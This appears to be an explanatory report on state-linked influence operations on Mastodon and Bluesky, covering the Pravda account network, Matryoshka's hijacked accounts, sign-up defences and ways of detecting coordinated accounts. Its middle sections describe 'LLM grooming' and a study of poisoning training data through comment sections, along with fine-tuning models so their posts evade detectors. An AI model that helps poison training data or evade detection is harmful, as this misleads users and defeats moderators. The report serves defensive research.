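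Few people seem to read the posts. Two of the busiest accounts on Bluesky had no followers after two weeks, and Zoé D. found no likes, reposts or comments from outside the operation. However, CheckFirst searched for new mirrored accounts with fewer than ten followers, so its sample would have missed any account that had built up an audience. Nobody has published comparable figures for Mastodon.

### Two partial views of one operation

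Antibot4Navalny, a collective that has tracked Russian bots since 2018, noticed the mirrored accounts on Bluesky at about the same time as IFTAS found the originals on Mastodon. The two groups began sharing their data.

The bridge between Mastodon and Bluesky gave the operators a second network to post on, but it also put posts from all the Mastodon servers into a single stream on Bluesky, where the repeated usernames, posting schedules and themes were much easier to spot than on any one server. Antibot4Navalny and IFTAS each had information the other lacked. Antibot4Navalny's observations led IFTAS to affected servers it had not known about, while IFTAS was in contact with Mastodon administrators, who could look up the email addresses behind the registrations.

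In November 2026, the operators began registering accounts on independent personal data servers, so they no longer need a bridge to reach Bluesky, and Bridgy Fed's blocklists cannot stop them. According to IFTAS, they register only a handful of accounts per server each day, which keeps them below the sign-up rate limits that would catch bulk registrations like those in the "Boom Protocol" spam. IFTAS is still tracking the new accounts by hand.

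### Who runs the accounts

There is strong evidence that many of the Mastodon accounts belong to one operation. They share biography templates, follow the same unusual sequence of steps, and post identical text that breaks off at the same word. It is harder to show that the people behind the Pravda websites also run the accounts. Anyone can write a program that copies a public website within minutes, and the websites and accounts may sometimes both copy the same Telegram channels.

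Published judgements about who runs the accounts have become more confident. In 2025 IFTAS believed the accounts "may be connected" to the Pravda network. Antibot4Navalny linked them to the network in April 2026, based on features such as the content they shared. In July Zoé D. called a connection probable, "although without formal proof". By December IFTAS was describing the operator, without qualification, as Portal Kombat, a Russian state-sponsored actor. IFTAS keeps some of its evidence private, so it may have better grounds than outsiders can check. On the public evidence alone, the connection still seems probable rather than proven.

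Investigators know much more about who built the websites. DFRLab found the logo of TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, on early versions of two sites in the network. TigerWeb's site shared an advertising code with fourteen of the news sites and at one time shared an internet address with another. These links confirmed Viginum's earlier findings. TigerWeb has worked for clients tied to the Russian-backed authorities in Crimea, and the EU has sanctioned both the company and its owner. These connections make state support plausible, but they do not show who ordered the Mastodon campaign.

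There is little evidence that language models wrote the posts. Zoé D. thought the profiles' structure and appearance seemed AI-generated, and some profile pictures probably were. But the biographies combine a job, a hobby and sometimes a city, which a few lines of ordinary code could do. A person or a model could have written the Odessa post, which condensed material from the Pravda sites and added hashtags. A dozen accounts then copied it word for word. Neither IFTAS nor CheckFirst describes any account holding a conversation with a stranger.

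### Are the posts meant for language models?

IFTAS says the operators want to overwhelm language models with pro-Russian content by spreading thousands of copies of each post, which would explain why they keep publishing even if almost nobody reads the posts. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, made a similar claim about the websites before the Mastodon accounts appeared. In February 2025 it warned that the Pravda network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported. This tactic is often called "LLM grooming".

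Text from the web can reach a chatbot's users through training or search. Developers train models on enormous collections of web pages, so a claim repeated on enough pages may change what a model learns. This influence is slow and very hard to trace. Many chatbots also search the web when someone asks a question, and may quote what they find. A search can pick up a page soon after it appears, and the chatbot often cites it.

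Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from a web crawl that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, they replaced existing comments with their own text. Of these planted comments, 71.9% survived when software extracted the text of the page. Only 5.5% of the remaining pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove repetitive, non-English or low-quality material. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that a planted comment on a randomly chosen page reaches the training data:

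$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

That is about 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training collection (0.067%). The researchers also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and the models came to prefer the favoured company. Later training on ordinary instructions removed much of this preference, especially in the larger models. In a model with 709 million parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained.

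The experiment shows that text from comment sections could enter training data, but it did not trace any fediverse posts there. Its filters also removed most non-English text, which would exclude many of the Pravda accounts' posts. Developers of multilingual models keep more of this text, and some take precautions. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network's domains from its training data as a defence against grooming. Such a filter would miss the same text on a Mastodon server, which may give the network's operators a reason to copy it there.

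DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia references, chatbot answers and Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Chatbots can also draw on social media posts. According to The Decoder, after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda sites, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian platform VK.

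In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply to NewsGuard in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not released its full set of questions or its scoring rules, had relied on obscure questions designed to get past safeguards, and had mixed up answers that repeated a false claim with answers that warned about it. They proposed instead that chatbots cited Pravda because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have written so little that a chatbot searching the web has to use whatever it can find.

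In April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five came from NewsGuard, three covered well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five asked about very specific details from Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, referred to a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support a falsehood. Nearly all the references came from Copilot.

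All 34 references appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or the very specific ones, and none in answers about the widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argued that if grooming worked, Pravda would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. They also pointed out that the network translates Russian material in bulk and does not seem to choose neglected subjects, which it would do if it were trying to fill gaps.

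Their results are a good reason to distrust the 33% figure as a guide to what ordinary users see, but they are less convincing as evidence against grooming, because the two explanations can both be true. A gap in reliable coverage explains why a chatbot turns to poor sources, but the chatbot can cite Pravda only because Pravda has published something on the subject. A network that republishes millions of items will fill many gaps even without targeting them. Lawfare notes that false stories can exploit data voids once they have spread through enough fringe sites, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target such gaps on purpose.

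The study also had only 13 different questions, though the researchers repeated them. It was a weak test of influence through training, because a model that had learned a false claim might repeat it without citing a source. Alyukov and colleagues called their work preliminary and said they could not rule out other explanations, including that the chatbots had made things up.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six popular chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Claude's answers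 were more likely to cite state-aligned sources when they failed to debunk a story than when they succeeded.

Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, found in a working paper that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This fits the view that both the shortage of reliable sources and the questionable material that fills the gap contribute to errors. The failure rates from these tests cannot be used to judge whether chatbots have improved since 2025, because the tests used different questions and definitions of failure.

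None of this research connects a chatbot's answer to a post on Mastodon or Bluesky. The operators' intentions are also uncertain. Zoé D. thinks they are trying to reach people, both in the West and in Russia. The accounts add popular hashtags to their posts and advertise Max, a Russian state-backed messaging app that requires a Russian phone number. Neither practice would be much use for training a language model. Operators who are paid by the post might also produce large numbers of posts whether or not they reach people or language models. Influencing language models is a plausible aim, but the evidence for it so far is mainly the volume of posts and the lack of readers.

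### Matryoshka and the hijacked Bluesky accounts

Matryoshka, named after the Russian nesting dolls, relies far more on impersonation. Its operators make fake articles and videos with the logos of real news organizations such as Reuters and France 24. Researchers think one aim is to get fact-checkers to debunk the fakes so that more people hear about them. Russian outlets can also cite the fakes as if they were Western reports.

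The Matryoshka operation was active on Bluesky by January 2025. *Russian disinfo network “Matryoshka” is migrating to Bluesky* describes four early videos that each began with a real professor, student or other expert talking about something unrelated to the war in Ukraine. *Operation Overload* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026) covers the campaign through January and February 2025, when its accounts were promoting right-wing German politics before the federal election. Many of the accounts impersonated moderately well-known people, including political candidates and university staff, who had not yet joined Bluesky, so their names were available and users looking for familiar people from Twitter had no genuine account to compare with the fake one.

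Doppelgänger, a separate Russian operation, was also trying out Bluesky around then, replying to people's posts with unrelated pro-Russian messages and cartoons. The heise online article *Russian disinformation campaigns discover Bluesky* reported signs that Bluesky's moderation was having some effect on the Matryoshka posts.

In April 2026 the operators of Matryoshka began taking over real accounts, including those of journalists, professors, a pollster in Texas and a Hollywood filmmaker, according to *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026), The Star's reprint of a *New York Times* article. An economist at the Colorado School of Mines, who rarely posted, learned from a reporter that his account had published a video that blamed police shortages on France's support for Ukraine. A political reporter in Baltimore learned of the takeover when Bluesky suspended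 her account for a video about an attempt to assassinate President Trump. The posts came in waves until at least mid-May, and Bluesky removed up to a couple of thousand of them.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, tracked about two hundred hijacked accounts and thought there were many more. According to Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026), a reprint of an AFP report, Bluesky said its own systems had not been breached and the attackers had probably used passwords leaked from other sites. Bluesky said most of the accounts were old and dormant, though press coverage concentrated on the prominent victims. By late May, the company had removed 4,907 accounts linked to state-backed influence activity, about twice the previous year's pace. That total covers all such operations, and Bluesky did not say how many of the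 accounts belonged to this one.

Stealing an account gives an operator a real name, a posting history and followers who may trust its owner. A stolen account also passes any check on whether it belongs to a distinct human, because its owner is one. Even so, the hijacked accounts' posts averaged only 50 views before Bluesky took them down. Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, warned against confusing the operators' skill with their influence. ISD's *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda* (2026) quotes him calling Matryoshka "a perception hack", meaning that its effect comes mainly from people believing it is powerful. If he is right, news coverage of the hijackings may have helped the operators more than the posts did.

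The attribution is firmer than for the Mastodon accounts. Clemson's researchers, working with a group of volunteer monitors called the dTeam, linked the hijackings to Matryoshka and to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company. The United States, the European Union and Britain have all sanctioned the company for information warfare, and Britain's Foreign Office says the Kremlin directs and pays it. Bluesky also described the activity as state-backed. The news reports do not include the technical evidence connecting the company to these break-ins, so outsiders must rely on Clemson's judgement. The company did not respond to the *Times*.

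Matryoshka uses generative AI. One hijacked account posted a video that used AI to impersonate a Canadian police official criticizing President Macron, and Bodnar says the operation has cloned the voices of celebrities, police officers and academics. But no one has published evidence that language models ran the accounts by writing the captions, choosing the victims or deciding when to post.

### Looking for a true swarm

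OpenAI has the clearest evidence that a language model wrote posts on Bluesky. *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (OpenAI, June 2025) describes a network of ChatGPT users in China whose accounts on X and Bluesky took both sides in American political arguments, especially over tariffs. The users had ChatGPT write comments and suggest the best times to post. They used its image generator to make logos for invented groups of American veterans, including one that appeared on a Bluesky profile. They also asked for code to collect profiles and follower lists from Bluesky.

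OpenAI could see its users' requests, so nobody has to guess from the style of the posts whether a model wrote them. OpenAI traced the operation to China but did not name a government agency or company behind it. Most of the examples it published came from X, so the size of the Bluesky part is unclear. The accounts attracted little genuine engagement, and OpenAI rated the operation 2 out of 6 on its Breakout Scale. The users asked a chatbot for help with separate tasks, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that they handed the whole operation over to agents.

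A swarm of persistent, adaptive agents, as Schroeder and colleagues define it, would go well beyond this. The Pravda accounts have invented identities, but they post identical text and seem to ignore everyone outside the operation. CheckFirst saw their operators switch hashtags and emoji, and in November 2026 the operators moved to new servers, but a few people editing a program could have made all these changes. The hijackers of Bluesky accounts used their victims' identities but did not try to hold conversations in their names.

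More capable swarms may already be active on these networks without anyone having noticed. The Pravda accounts were easy to link because they repeated themselves so much. Accounts that each wrote something different could not be linked this way. Zoé D. also could not determine how far the known operation extended across the fediverse, partly because some servers hide their accounts from outsiders.

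Model developers also can't see every influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. The operation ran some AI models on its own computers, and OpenAI learned about it because someone connected with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit status reports.

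Getting accounts onto enough servers may no longer be the main obstacle to running a swarm on the fediverse. The people behind the Pravda accounts have already placed thousands, some of which are months old. They could switch these accounts from a program that copies news items to agents that write posts and replies, without registering any new ones.

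## Barriers at registration

The operators of the Pravda accounts had to get each one past a sign-up page, and thousands got through. A barrier on that page makes each account cost more to create. A newcomer pays that cost once, while an operator pays it for every account, so the barrier works if the operator's total cost exceeds what the accounts are worth.

IFTAS's *Advertorials and Auto Boosting Account Creation* (2025) warns about an advertising business whose customers can have extra Mastodon accounts repost their paid articles automatically. The business relies on accounts on other people's servers, and an automated tool may register them. Because each account is worth very little, even a small registration charge would probably make the business unprofitable, but it would hardly deter a government-funded operation.

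### What attackers and newcomers pay

A rate limit caps the number of sign-ups a server accepts in a given period, from one network address or in total. Honest newcomers rarely notice it. It is suited to stopping crude floods like the one in May 2023, when sign-ups on mastodon.social jumped from about three a minute to 900. Renaud Chaput, a programmer who worked on Mastodon, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that nothing in the software could detect the surge, and he briefly closed registration on two large servers.

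According to Sunny Garden's *Spam Comes To The Fediverse* (2023), the spammers registered through botnets, networks of hijacked machines, which gave them hundreds of IP addresses. This would have weakened a limit on registrations per address. Using a botnet doesn't get around a daily limit on the server's total registrations, but an attacker who uses up that limit shuts out everyone else for the rest of the day.

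CAPTCHAs are puzzles that are supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the traffic lights in a set of photographs. Masto.host's *testing custom code to fight spam registration on mastodon*, from a company that hosts Mastodon servers, calls them an ugly solution. They make users do the work and cause accessibility problems, since a newcomer who cannot see the pictures may be unable to register. A good CAPTCHA also either depends on an outside company or needs constant improvement. Attackers can buy solutions in bulk for well under a cent each, and image-reading models can solve many of the puzzles directly.

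Proof of work requires the newcomer's computer to solve a puzzle. The server sends a random string, and the computer must find a number that, when combined with the string and put through a scrambling function called a hash, produces an output beginning with $k$ zero bits. The only known method is trial and error, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so adding 1 to $k$ doubles the expected work. The server can check the answer by computing the hash once.

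Suppose the puzzle takes an old phone ten seconds. A rented machine a hundred times as fast could solve a thousand puzzles in 100 seconds. If the server makes the puzzle sixty times harder, the phone's owner has to wait ten minutes, and the operator still gets a thousand accounts in an hour and forty minutes. The hundredfold difference in speed is Douceur's resource ratio, and it is the same for every choice of $k$.

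Most servers also ask newcomers to confirm an email address, and many refuse addresses from disposable providers, which give anyone a temporary inbox. *Blocking disposable email domains in Mastodon* (2024), by an administrator of the server a2mi.social, describes a script that regularly copies a public list of these providers into the server's blocklist. People who use disposable addresses for privacy have to sign up with a different address. The spammers of 2023 used Gmail and Hotmail, which a server can't refuse without turning away a large share of its real applicants. In practice, the block leaves part of the screening to Google and Microsoft, since an attacker has to get accounts from them first.

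Some administrators treat sign-ups differently depending on where they come from. The script in shleeable's *(manual approval) Limiting signups from TOR Endpoints (using cron)* requires a moderator to approve every sign-up that arrives through Tor, a service that hides its users' network addresses. It doesn't affect other sign-ups. A dissident using Tor can still join, but has to wait for approval.

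Invitations require a newcomer to know a member or find one willing to help, but an attacker needs only one account on the server to invite more. An invitation system is Douceur's vouching rule with only one voucher required, and it fails as he predicted. One administrator had told CheckFirst that operators use their first accepted account to invite others, and in May IFTAS (2026) reported that the Pravda accounts were creating invitation links with no limit on their use. A server can reduce the damage by letting only established members invite people and by limiting how many times each link can be used.

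Written applications take the most human time of any registration barrier. In Mastodon's approval mode, newcomers write a few sentences about why they want to join, and each account is held until a moderator has read them. Newcomers wait hours or days, and some presumably join another server in the meantime. Attackers used to need a person to write a suitable application for each server, which made small specialist communities poor targets.

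### The February 2024 wave

In mid-February 2024, newly created accounts on many servers began posting invitations to a Japanese troll group's server on Discord, a chat service. *Cyberbullying Gone Global*, by Fyra Labs, found that the posts framed someone else for the spam. The spam lasted almost a week, and Sunny Garden (2024) attributed it to one group of Japanese children upset with another.

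Spammers used scripts to register accounts with random names on Mastodon servers and on servers running Misskey, another fediverse program. Earlier spammers had targeted large servers such as mastodon.social, but these accounts appeared on smaller and even abandoned servers with open registration, according to TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing number of spam attacks*. Abandoned servers still deliver posts but have no one to close the spam accounts.

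Eugen Rochko, then Mastodon's chief executive, urged administrators to turn on approval mode and block disposable email addresses. Mastodon then released version 4.2.8, which closed registration by default. Until then, a server was open to new accounts unless its owner changed the setting.

The new default did not protect servers whose owners had stopped installing updates, and it did not apply to Misskey. Another wave of spam came in October 2024. IFTAS's *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) also traced this one to a quarrel between what appeared to be young people in Japan. Someone had built a Discord bot that could open an account on an open server and post repeatedly, mentioning ten people each time. Hundreds of thousands of users received notifications, including some on Bluesky, which the spam reached through bridges. Most of it came from Misskey servers.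 Perhaps the attackers had moved to software that still left registration open, or perhaps they used Misskey because it is popular in Japan.

Neither wave needed a language model. Children with scripts could fill the network with spam because enough servers let anyone register. Approval mode was a good defense against them because the scripts did not write convincing applications.

### Applications written by language models

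Kyle Kingsbury helps run woof.group, a Mastodon server for about six hundred queer people interested in leather. Applicants write a sentence or two about their connection to the community. This keeps the server on topic and shows that they can read instructions. It also kept out all but a handful of spammers in almost six years.

In July 2025 Kingsbury described an application that named specific interests, mentioned consent and used the community's vocabulary. It sounded slightly machine-written to him, but so did some applications from real people, and he approved it. A few hours later the account posted an advertisement for a market-research report on graphene batteries.

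Accounts with the same username had applied to other small servers, including one with seven users, with text tailored to each. Kingsbury strongly suspected that the market-research company or a subcontractor had automated the whole process, using a language model to study each server and write the application. He called the company but had not heard back when he wrote. His evidence was circumstantial: the style of the text, audiences too small to justify a human writer's time, and posts that incorrectly described the reports they advertised.

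Administrators quickly connected the accounts because they shared a name and linked to the same website. Kingsbury thought these mistakes would be trivial to correct. The accounts also posted obvious advertising straight away, with no attempt at a persona. Kingsbury thought plausible personal posts would be harder to produce, but broadly feasible with the language models of the time. Without these weaknesses, a moderator would have only the application to judge, and a few sentences are too little to distinguish convincing generated text from a person's writing. This is even harder when applicants write in a second language or use a model to tidy their grammar, because their own words may look generated.

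A moderator who rejects every application that seems machine-written will also turn away some real people. For a closeted or isolated person, a server like woof.group may be the only community of its kind they can reach. Kingsbury considered interviewing applicants, but interviews take time and applicants may be able to fake them. He also considered meeting every newcomer in person, but that would exclude many of the people who need the server most. He expected forums like his to become untenable, perhaps within five or ten years.

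Tim Bray, who replied to the post, belongs to a server that charges $50 a year, and doubted that any existing spam business could survive such a fee. Fifty accounts there would cost $2,500 a year. A major advantage of a fee is that better language models do not reduce it. But it excludes people who cannot afford it, and paying by card may reveal a name that the applicant wanted to hide.

### How many applications a volunteer can read

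A volunteer who gets ten applications a day and spends two minutes on each will spend 20 minutes a day reviewing them. Even an obscure site can attract that many applications. *Spam signups on a lone fediverse server* (2021) describes a barely active video server that received about ten spam profiles a day whenever registration was open.

On 30 August 2026 Michael Szell of datasci.social reported that attempted sign-ups there had risen by more than 1,000% in the past weeks. Szell (2026) blamed AI bots and added a rule, "Only human users", though he said they wouldn't care. An increase of 1,000% means eleven times as many applications:

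$$10 \times 11 \times 2 \text{ minutes} = 220 \text{ minutes} = 3 \text{ hours } 40 \text{ minutes}$$

This is an illustration, because Szell did not give the number of sign-ups, and automatic checks may stop some attempts before a moderator sees them. It still shows how quickly reviewing applications becomes more than a volunteer can do in an evening. A language model can write all 110 applications for a few cents.

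More false applications also mean more mistakes. Suppose two of the original ten daily applications came from real people, and only the false ones increased. The volunteer now faces 108 false applications and two real ones each day. A volunteer who recognizes 95% of the false ones would have let in about three a week before and would let in about 38 now, compared with at most 14 real people. Nearly three-quarters of the new members would be false, even though the volunteer is as accurate as before. Spending only 30 seconds on each application would reduce the reading to 55 minutes a day, but would probably cause more errors of both kinds.

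Administrators could use software to sort the queue. This works as long as false applications have some feature in common, but an attacker showed in September 2026 that this may not last long.

### The "Boom Protocol" registrations

The bulk registrations that began that month are named after "BoomProtocolProbe", a label connected with the accounts. Administrators first looked for a recurring pattern in the usernames and held matching accounts for approval. One administrator used a network rule to identify the software sending the requests and block them before they reached Mastodon. Others set up their databases to handle matching accounts automatically, or suspended them with Fediponics, a moderation tool then in testing.

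All these filters depended on something the attacker could change, and the attacker changed it several times within days. IFTAS asked administrators to exchange details in private, in case the attacker was reading their public posts. One administrator announced a fix that took about two minutes to install but would share it only by private message. Secrecy probably made such fixes last longer, though a server owner who knew no other administrators would have had more trouble getting them.

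Approval mode kept the accounts from posting, but a Japanese server owner explains in *購読スパムとかフォローだけスパムとか* (Spiegel, 2026) that false accounts pile up in the approval queue and bury the real applications. An attacker can therefore keep newcomers out of a server without getting any account approved. On 21 September, the admin of the Italian server mastodon.uno wrote that some better-equipped servers had overcome the attack, but that poliverso.org had gone offline several times in the preceding days (mastodon admin, 2026).

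Mastodon's engineers said they were looking for ways to reduce the spam. Spiegel quotes them as saying these would probably involve deep changes to the sign-up process that "may break sign-up from existing applications". Phone apps create accounts through a programming interface, and a script can send the same requests. If Mastodon adds a compulsory step, an app can't register new accounts until its developer adds the step too. Until then, its users would have to sign up through a web browser, and an app that nobody maintains may never be updated. Updating Mastodon's own apps would not be enough, because other developers make many of the apps people use.

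IFTAS does not say who was behind the registrations or what they wanted, and nobody else has publicly established either. The word "probe" might mean that someone was testing the network's defences, but an attacker can choose any label. The accounts could also have been created for a later spam campaign, as a prank, or to wear out the moderators.

The evidence that AI agents created the accounts is thin. IFTAS lists the episode on its home page under "GenAI Agentic bulk account creation", and the Italian administrator also blamed AI bots, but neither has published evidence of a model choosing the next move. The rapid changes fit an agent told to keep trying, but a person editing a script could also make several changes in a few days. The repeated label and the recognizable software suggest a simple script, though an agent could have written it. Given its advice about secrecy, IFTAS may have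 better evidence that it has not published. Szell's surge began earlier, and no one has shown that the same attacker caused it.

### A few accounts a day on many servers

Whoever was behind them, the Boom Protocol registrations were easy to notice because they came in bulk. A patient operator can stay below any rate limit by spreading the sign-ups out. If each of $n$ servers accepts $r$ new accounts a day from the operator without anyone becoming suspicious, the operator gains

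$$n \times r$$

accounts a day. With 180 servers and three accounts a day on each, that makes 540 a day, or more than 16,000 in a month. No administrator sees more than three. Cutting the limit to one would still allow 180 a day, and on any server that applied it to all sign-ups it would keep out nearly every honest newcomer.

The Pravda operation has been slower than this. By late May 2026, IFTAS had counted more than 2,500 of its accounts on 180 Mastodon servers, an average of about 14 per server after eight months. A rate limit strict enough to catch one sign-up every couple of weeks would effectively close registration.

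Spreading registrations across many servers also weakens the other barriers. Each administrator can judge only the few applications that reach their own server, and three convincing ones seem to come from three different people. Only someone who compares registrations across servers can see the common pattern, and each server keeps private the email and network addresses that would make the comparison easy.

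### Posts from less careful servers

A server's sign-up rules apply only to its own accounts. Suppose b.example reviews every application by hand and a.example admits anyone. A swarm operator who wants to reach Ben on b.example can open an account on a.example and mention him in a post. The post reaches b.example with a valid signature, even if nobody on that server follows the author, and the operator never has to apply for an account there.

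*Crypto Spam Attacks on Fediverse* (Hachyderm, 2023) describes how the moderators of Hachyderm, a Mastodon server popular with technology workers, limited mastodon.social and then Mastodon World, another big server, as cryptocurrency spam spread through them in 2023. So many other servers were then targeted that Hachyderm stopped announcing each case separately and kept a running list. Limiting mastodon.social stopped its spam from reaching people who did not follow the senders, but it did the same to posts from the server's many ordinary users.

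An administrator can also filter posts from other servers. During the February 2024 wave, noellabo (2024), who runs the Japanese server fedibird.com, released a modification to Mastodon that rejects such posts if their text matches a pattern the administrator has set. This suits spam that repeats the same invitation thousands of times, but it would do little against a swarm whose accounts each write something different.

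Large open servers still drew complaints in late 2026. In November Gultsch (2026), who runs his own server, asked other users whether they too were getting "absurd" amounts of spam from mastodon.social, though this is only one person's impression. In October the owner of a server called the Wandering Shop, who posts as Managing Barista and Janitor (2026), had appealed to moderators elsewhere to adopt moderated sign-ups, share better tools and enforce basic rules. Much of the benefit of careful screening goes to people on other servers, so the appeal makes sense, but an owner who is short of time has little incentive to do the screening.

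Even if every server screened newcomers carefully, attackers could still use accounts approved years earlier. In September 2026, Managing Barista and Janitor reported that attackers had taken over dozens and perhaps hundreds of accounts on dozens of servers by trying passwords stolen from other sites. The following month, hijacked accounts were mentioning 30 to 40 people at a time and posting links that reportedly led to malicious software.

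Jerry, who runs the server infosec.exchange, suspended hundreds of compromised accounts in 48 hours, only two of which belonged to his own users. In IFTAS's *“share.google” Spam* (2026), he offers other administrators a database command that replaces the password of every account that has been inactive for six months or more and logs it out everywhere. The owners can return by resetting their passwords if they still have the email address they signed up with.

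## Detecting coordination instead of machine-written text

Some false accounts will get past any sign-up page, so moderators also need ways to find them afterwards. Looking for posts written by a language model works poorly on social networks. Even a perfect text detector would miss much of the problem, because a swarm gives a false impression of how many people hold a view. Comparing accounts with one another addresses that deception more directly, but the quality of the comparison depends on the records available, and most Mastodon servers have only a small part of the network's records.

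### Why single posts and single accounts reveal little

Text detectors look for statistical patterns, such as a preference for very predictable words. An essay has hundreds of words in which such a pattern can appear, but a social media post may have only fifteen. In 2023, the detectors that Yang and Menczer tried could not reliably tell the fox8 botnet's posts from human ones.

An operator can now disguise a model's style very cheaply. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, sampled 11,000 tweets on topics such as abortion and Brexit, all from before March 2022, to reduce the chance that a model had written any of them. They had four language models write tweets that took the same positions on the same topics. They also fine-tuned each model, which means training it further on examples, with up to 2,000 ordinary tweets so that it would pick up the style. This cost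 between 3 cents and $26 per model and took three hours at most. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of correct judgements fell sharply:

| Judge | Tweets from GPT-4o | Tweets from fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same model's output | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human participants | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Guessing would score about 50%. Tweets from the ordinary version of GPT-4o were recognizable by their length and excessive emojis, but fine-tuning removed most of these differences. The 71.6% accuracy is also optimistic because it requires thousands of labelled samples from the operator's private model. Accuracy dropped further when Dawkins and colleagues instead trained detectors on the output of a closely related fine-tuned model. They tested only English tweets but expected the results to carry over to networks with similarly short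 posts, such as Bluesky.

It isn't clear what a text detector should count as machine-written. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) argues that researchers' broad, vague definitions make their tests inconsistent, and that accurate detection is impossible in many practical cases. Honest people also use models to translate or tidy their posts, and Dawkins and colleagues warn that detectors may wrongly flag some groups more often than others. A server that banned machine-written text would lose some of these people without removing sockpuppets whose posts a human had typed.

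A whole account offers more evidence than one post, such as the account's age, followers and posting schedule. However, detectors trained on older bots can be less accurate on accounts run by language models. BotSim, a simulated botnet of such accounts, has become a common test. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) reports that bot detectors trained on traditional datasets lose accuracy on BotSim. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) describes a similar test of detectors trained on TwiBot-22, a collection of labelled Twitter accounts, against BotSim and three other simulated botnets. Because all these botnets are simulated, detectors may perform differently against a real swarm.

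Detectors do better when they can train on labelled examples from the botnet they are looking for, which a moderator facing a new swarm doesn't have. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a detector that outperformed 11 others, but it was trained on part of the BotSim and fox8 data and tested on the rest.

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) notes that Fox8's accounts may look normal individually but post and interact in strikingly similar ways. Checking each account separately leaves out these similarities.

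### How to find accounts that act together

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method that later detectors use. An investigator first guesses at something independent people would rarely do, such as using the same five hashtags in the same order on the same day, and records that behaviour for every account with enough activity to judge. A program then scores how similar each pair of accounts is and links the most similar pairs. Finally, a person inspects the clusters of linked accounts.

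The method needs no examples of known bots, and it can use almost any behaviour. Pacheco and colleagues tried five on Twitter. They found accounts that passed usernames around, posted the same images about the Hong Kong protests, repeated hashtag sequences before the 2018 US midterm elections, retweeted the same messages about the Syrian civil war, or promoted cryptocurrencies within the same half-hour periods. They chose hashtag sequences because they expected operators to reword their posts with language models. Operators still have to include a hashtag to reach the people who follow it, however they word the rest.

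A small example shows how the scoring works. Suppose an investigator can see whom 1,000 accounts follow, and three of them follow these accounts:

| Account | Follows |
|---|---|
| Erin | newspaper, comedian, coin dealer, local candidate |
| Frank | coin dealer, local candidate, poet, trading adviser |
| Grace | newspaper, comedian, gardener, baker |

Half of the 1,000 accounts follow the newspaper and half follow the comedian. Only five follow each of the others.

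Erin has two follows in common with Frank and two with Grace, so a simple count makes the pairs look equally similar. But it isn't surprising that Erin and Grace both follow a newspaper that half the network follows. The investigator therefore gives each followed account a weight that shrinks as it becomes more popular. If $n$ of the $N$ accounts follow it, a common choice is

$$w = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N}{n}\right)$$

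The newspaper and the comedian each get a weight of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and each of the others gets $\ln 201 \approx 5.30$. A standard measure called cosine similarity then compares what two accounts share with everything they follow. It runs from 0, for accounts with nothing in common, to 1. For Erin and Frank it is

$$\frac{2 \times 5.30^2}{\sqrt{2 \times 1.10^2 + 2 \times 5.30^2} \times \sqrt{4 \times 5.30^2}} \approx 0.69$$

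and for Erin and Grace it is

$$\frac{2 \times 1.10^2}{2 \times 1.10^2 + 2 \times 5.30^2} \approx 0.04$$

Frank and Grace score 0. If the investigator links pairs that score above 0.5, only Erin and Frank get a link.

Erin and Frank may be fake followers sold to both the coin dealer and the candidate, or they may be neighbours who collect coins. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so the investigator has to look at other evidence, such as when the accounts registered and what else they do. Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting every cluster by hand, because their method does not show whether a group is malicious or automated.

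### How much similarity is suspicious

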